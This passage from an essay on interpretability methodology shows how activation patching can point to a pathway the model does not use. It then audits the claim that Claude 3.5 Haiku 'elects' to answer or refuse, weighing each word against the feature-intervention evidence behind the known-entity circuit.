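### Patching a pathway the model doesn't use

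Patching can also point to the wrong mechanism. Suppose part of a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a familiar name and −1 for an unfamiliar one, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would raise the score for answering a question, but it is 0 on every normal input. The model gets its information about the name from another component, which adds 1 to the score when the name is familiar.

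A researcher who doesn't know this patches the direction (1, 1), using a familiar name as the source and an unfamiliar one as the recipient. The familiar activation, (1, 0), contains 0.5 of this direction, and the unfamiliar one, (−1, 0), contains −0.5. The patch makes up the difference:

$$(-1,\,0) + 1 \times (1,\,1) = (0,\,1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the score rises by 1, exactly as it would for a familiar name. The researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses this direction to register familiar names. Patching the two numbers separately would reveal the mistake, because neither patch would change the score. Later parts of the model don't use the first number, and the second is 0 for both names.

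Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about such cases. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions may activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, among other arguments, that explanations found this way still help people predict and manipulate the model. Both sides have a point in the example. It is true that adding this direction makes the model more likely to answer, which is useful to someone who wants that effect, but a claim about what the model normally uses needs further evidence.

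### Does the model "elect" to answer?

In its audit of *Circuit Tracing*, Discourse Depot criticised the word "elects" in a clause about circuits "which determine whether it elects to answer a factual question or profess ignorance". The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports the experiments behind this clause, and there are enough of them for a full audit.

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with the name Michael Batkin, which it had no information about. The model continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Developers train the Assistant character to avoid guessing, and the researchers wanted to know what this training had changed inside the model.

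The researchers traced the apology to a group of features that they labelled "can't answer". Two other groups activated these features, one that is active in chats generally and one for unknown names. Features related to sport raised the scores of various sports as possible answers, but not by enough for the model to name one. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

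They then changed the features directly:

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Apology | Boost "known answer" and "known entity" features | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" features | Not enough to cause a refusal |
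| A paper by Josh Batson | Apology | Activate "known answer" features | A made-up answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A well-known paper that he didn't write | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" features | Eventually a refusal |

"Elects" and "determine" come from the clause itself, while "default" and "inhibits" come from Lindsey and colleagues' account of the circuit. They disclaim one implication of "elects", that the model has a deeper awareness of what it knows. They consider it unclear whether it does or whether it just makes a plausible guess based on how familiar the name is. Other implications remain:

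| Word | Implication | Rival description | Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Default" | "Can't answer" features are active in any chat unless others suppress them | They respond only to questions about unfamiliar names | Measure them across many kinds of chat; remove what suppresses them | General chat features activate them directly; removing the suppression had a partial effect | Supported for the traced questions, open for chats in general |
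| "Inhibits" | "Known answer" features weaken "can't answer" features | The two groups respond to the same names but don't affect each other | Change the first group and measure the second | Boosting the first weakened the second, and suppressing it strengthened the second | Supported, at high strengths |
| "Elects" | A process compares answering with declining and chooses one | Separate groups of features raise different words' scores, and the highest score usually wins | Look for a part that represents both options and responds to their comparison | The rival explains the reported results | Untested and unnecessary |
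| "Elects" | The choice depends on whether the model knows the answer | It depends on whether the name is familiar | Ask about a familiar person when the model doesn't know the answer | The Karpathy question produced a false answer | Contradicted in this case |
| "Determine" | These features settle whether the model answers | They are one influence among several | Change them by normal amounts and check whether the reply always follows | Activating "unknown name" features didn't stop the Jordan answer; other effects needed high strengths | Too strong |

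"Inhibits" is the best supported of these words. In both neuroscience and everyday use, it can mean that more of one thing leads to less of another, and the researchers found this when they changed the "known answer" features in either direction. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer agree with the effects they had traced. They therefore give more weight to changes in the model's replies, which this problem doesn't affect. Boosting random features by the same amount would show how much of the effect on the replies comes from the size of the disturbance.

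"Default" is reasonable for the questions about people, since the chat format helps to activate the "can't answer" features. But if an apology were the complete default, suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question should have produced one every time. The model only sometimes expressed uncertainty, perhaps because other features were still promoting "Basketball" directly. Measuring the "can't answer" features when a user asks for a poem or a translation would also be useful. If they are inactive there, "active when someone asks about a person" would be a better description. Lindsey and colleagues also call the model "skeptical of user requests by default", which adds an attitude that these experiments didn't measure.

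"Elects" should be dropped because it suggests that something weighs the options. Lindsey and colleagues describe the features for sports as "outvoted" (their quotation marks) by those for an apology. "Outvoted" is closer to the mechanism, because votes can add up to a result without anybody choosing it.

The Karpathy question also raises a problem with the label "known answer". Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a feature's activation, from its content, which is what the activation represents. The interventions show that the vehicle affects the reply, but the label is a claim about content. That claim seems to be wrong here, because the features were weakly active even though the model didn't know a paper by Karpathy. "Familiar name" fits better, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for the mistake.

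Research on other models supports this reading. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions for known and unknown entities. Steering along them could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Lindsey and colleagues failed to produce a similar refusal with the Jordan question, so the failure may be specific to their model, features or method. In an unreviewed forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, similar steering worked in Arabic even where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. This again suggests that such features are related to recognising a name rather than having the right facts.

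Other groups of features might explain the same replies, and Lindsey and colleagues say that the features they found give only a partial explanation. A natural next test is an interchange intervention, which would copy the "known answer" activations from the Jordan question into the Batkin question without increasing them. The original experiments needed high intervention strengths, which suggests that the model would often still apologize.

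This version fits the evidence: "Features that respond to familiar names weaken features that promote an apology, and strong changes to the first group can change whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers." An introduction could use a shorter correction, such as that the circuits "influence whether it answers a factual question or professes ignorance".

### Would careful wording make papers unreadable?

Even the known-entity circuit, with only a few groups of features, would be hard to follow if names like N1 replaced the labels.

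The audit keeps nearly all of these labels and mostly changes verbs. Replacing "determine" with "influence" and "elects to answer" with "answers" makes the clause two words shorter. Some corrections make a sentence longer, such as adding that an effect appeared only at high strengths, but a writer can often leave this detail for the body of the paper. Nobody has measured how much a word like "elects" misleads interpretability researchers, so the case for changing it is strongest when the change adds no words.

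Labels can also be provisional. Lindsey and colleagues describe theirs as very rough interpretations, and they chose them before measuring the effects of their interventions. Choosing the labels first prevents researchers from picking one to suit the result.

### Would it stop useful exploration?

Testing every implication of every word would take too long. Barez and colleagues admit that evaluating a method on all five of their dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. If researchers had to test this thoroughly before using any metaphor, they would probably propose fewer ideas.

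Requiring a test of the claim behind a metaphor is more reasonable if the requirement applies only to conclusions. Lindsey and colleagues started from a hypothesis that familiar names suppress a default refusal. If so, boosting the "known answer" features should make the model invent a sport for Batkin, and they checked that it did. The word "default" was useful before anyone had tested it because it suggested the experiment. An auditor with limited time could start with control claims in titles and abstracts, and skip anything clearly presented as a guess.

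Williams and colleagues argue that examining concepts can lead to more experiments. One of their supporting examples concerns the word "belief". In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to detect from a model's activations whether statements were true, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised poorly. They also argued that information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it appropriately. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to deal with the poor generalisation, and used interventions to test whether the information affected the model's outputs.

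Another example is "introspection". Early studies measured only whether models described themselves accurately. The philosopher Long pointed out that a model could give an accurate description using general knowledge about systems like itself, and proposed experiments to rule out that explanation. He and interpretability researchers then tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. If it could, general knowledge would be a less likely explanation for its accuracy.

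Williams and colleagues also answer the charge that philosophy is armchair speculation by saying that some philosophers now replicate interpretability experiments and design tests. They accept that many philosophers know too little about the field, but point to a growing number with technical training. They answer sceptics who ask for proof of progress by citing technical papers that refer to philosophical work on causation. These citations are weak evidence, because the research might have gone the same way without the philosophical work. The work on beliefs and introspection is more convincing, because the criticism led to different experiments.

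Williams and colleagues are less persuasive in replying to the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They say that doing it well requires training and knowledge of the literature, and that philosophers are often better placed to question basic assumptions. That may be true of a concept like belief, which has a long history of debate. For "elects" or "gates", knowing the experiments matters at least as much, as Discourse Depot's audit of the claim about planned rhymes showed. Williams and colleagues recommend that researchers ask philosophers to comment on their drafts. For a control claim, the philosopher would also need to see the failed interventions, because the Jordan question is one of the main reasons to replace "determine" with "influence".
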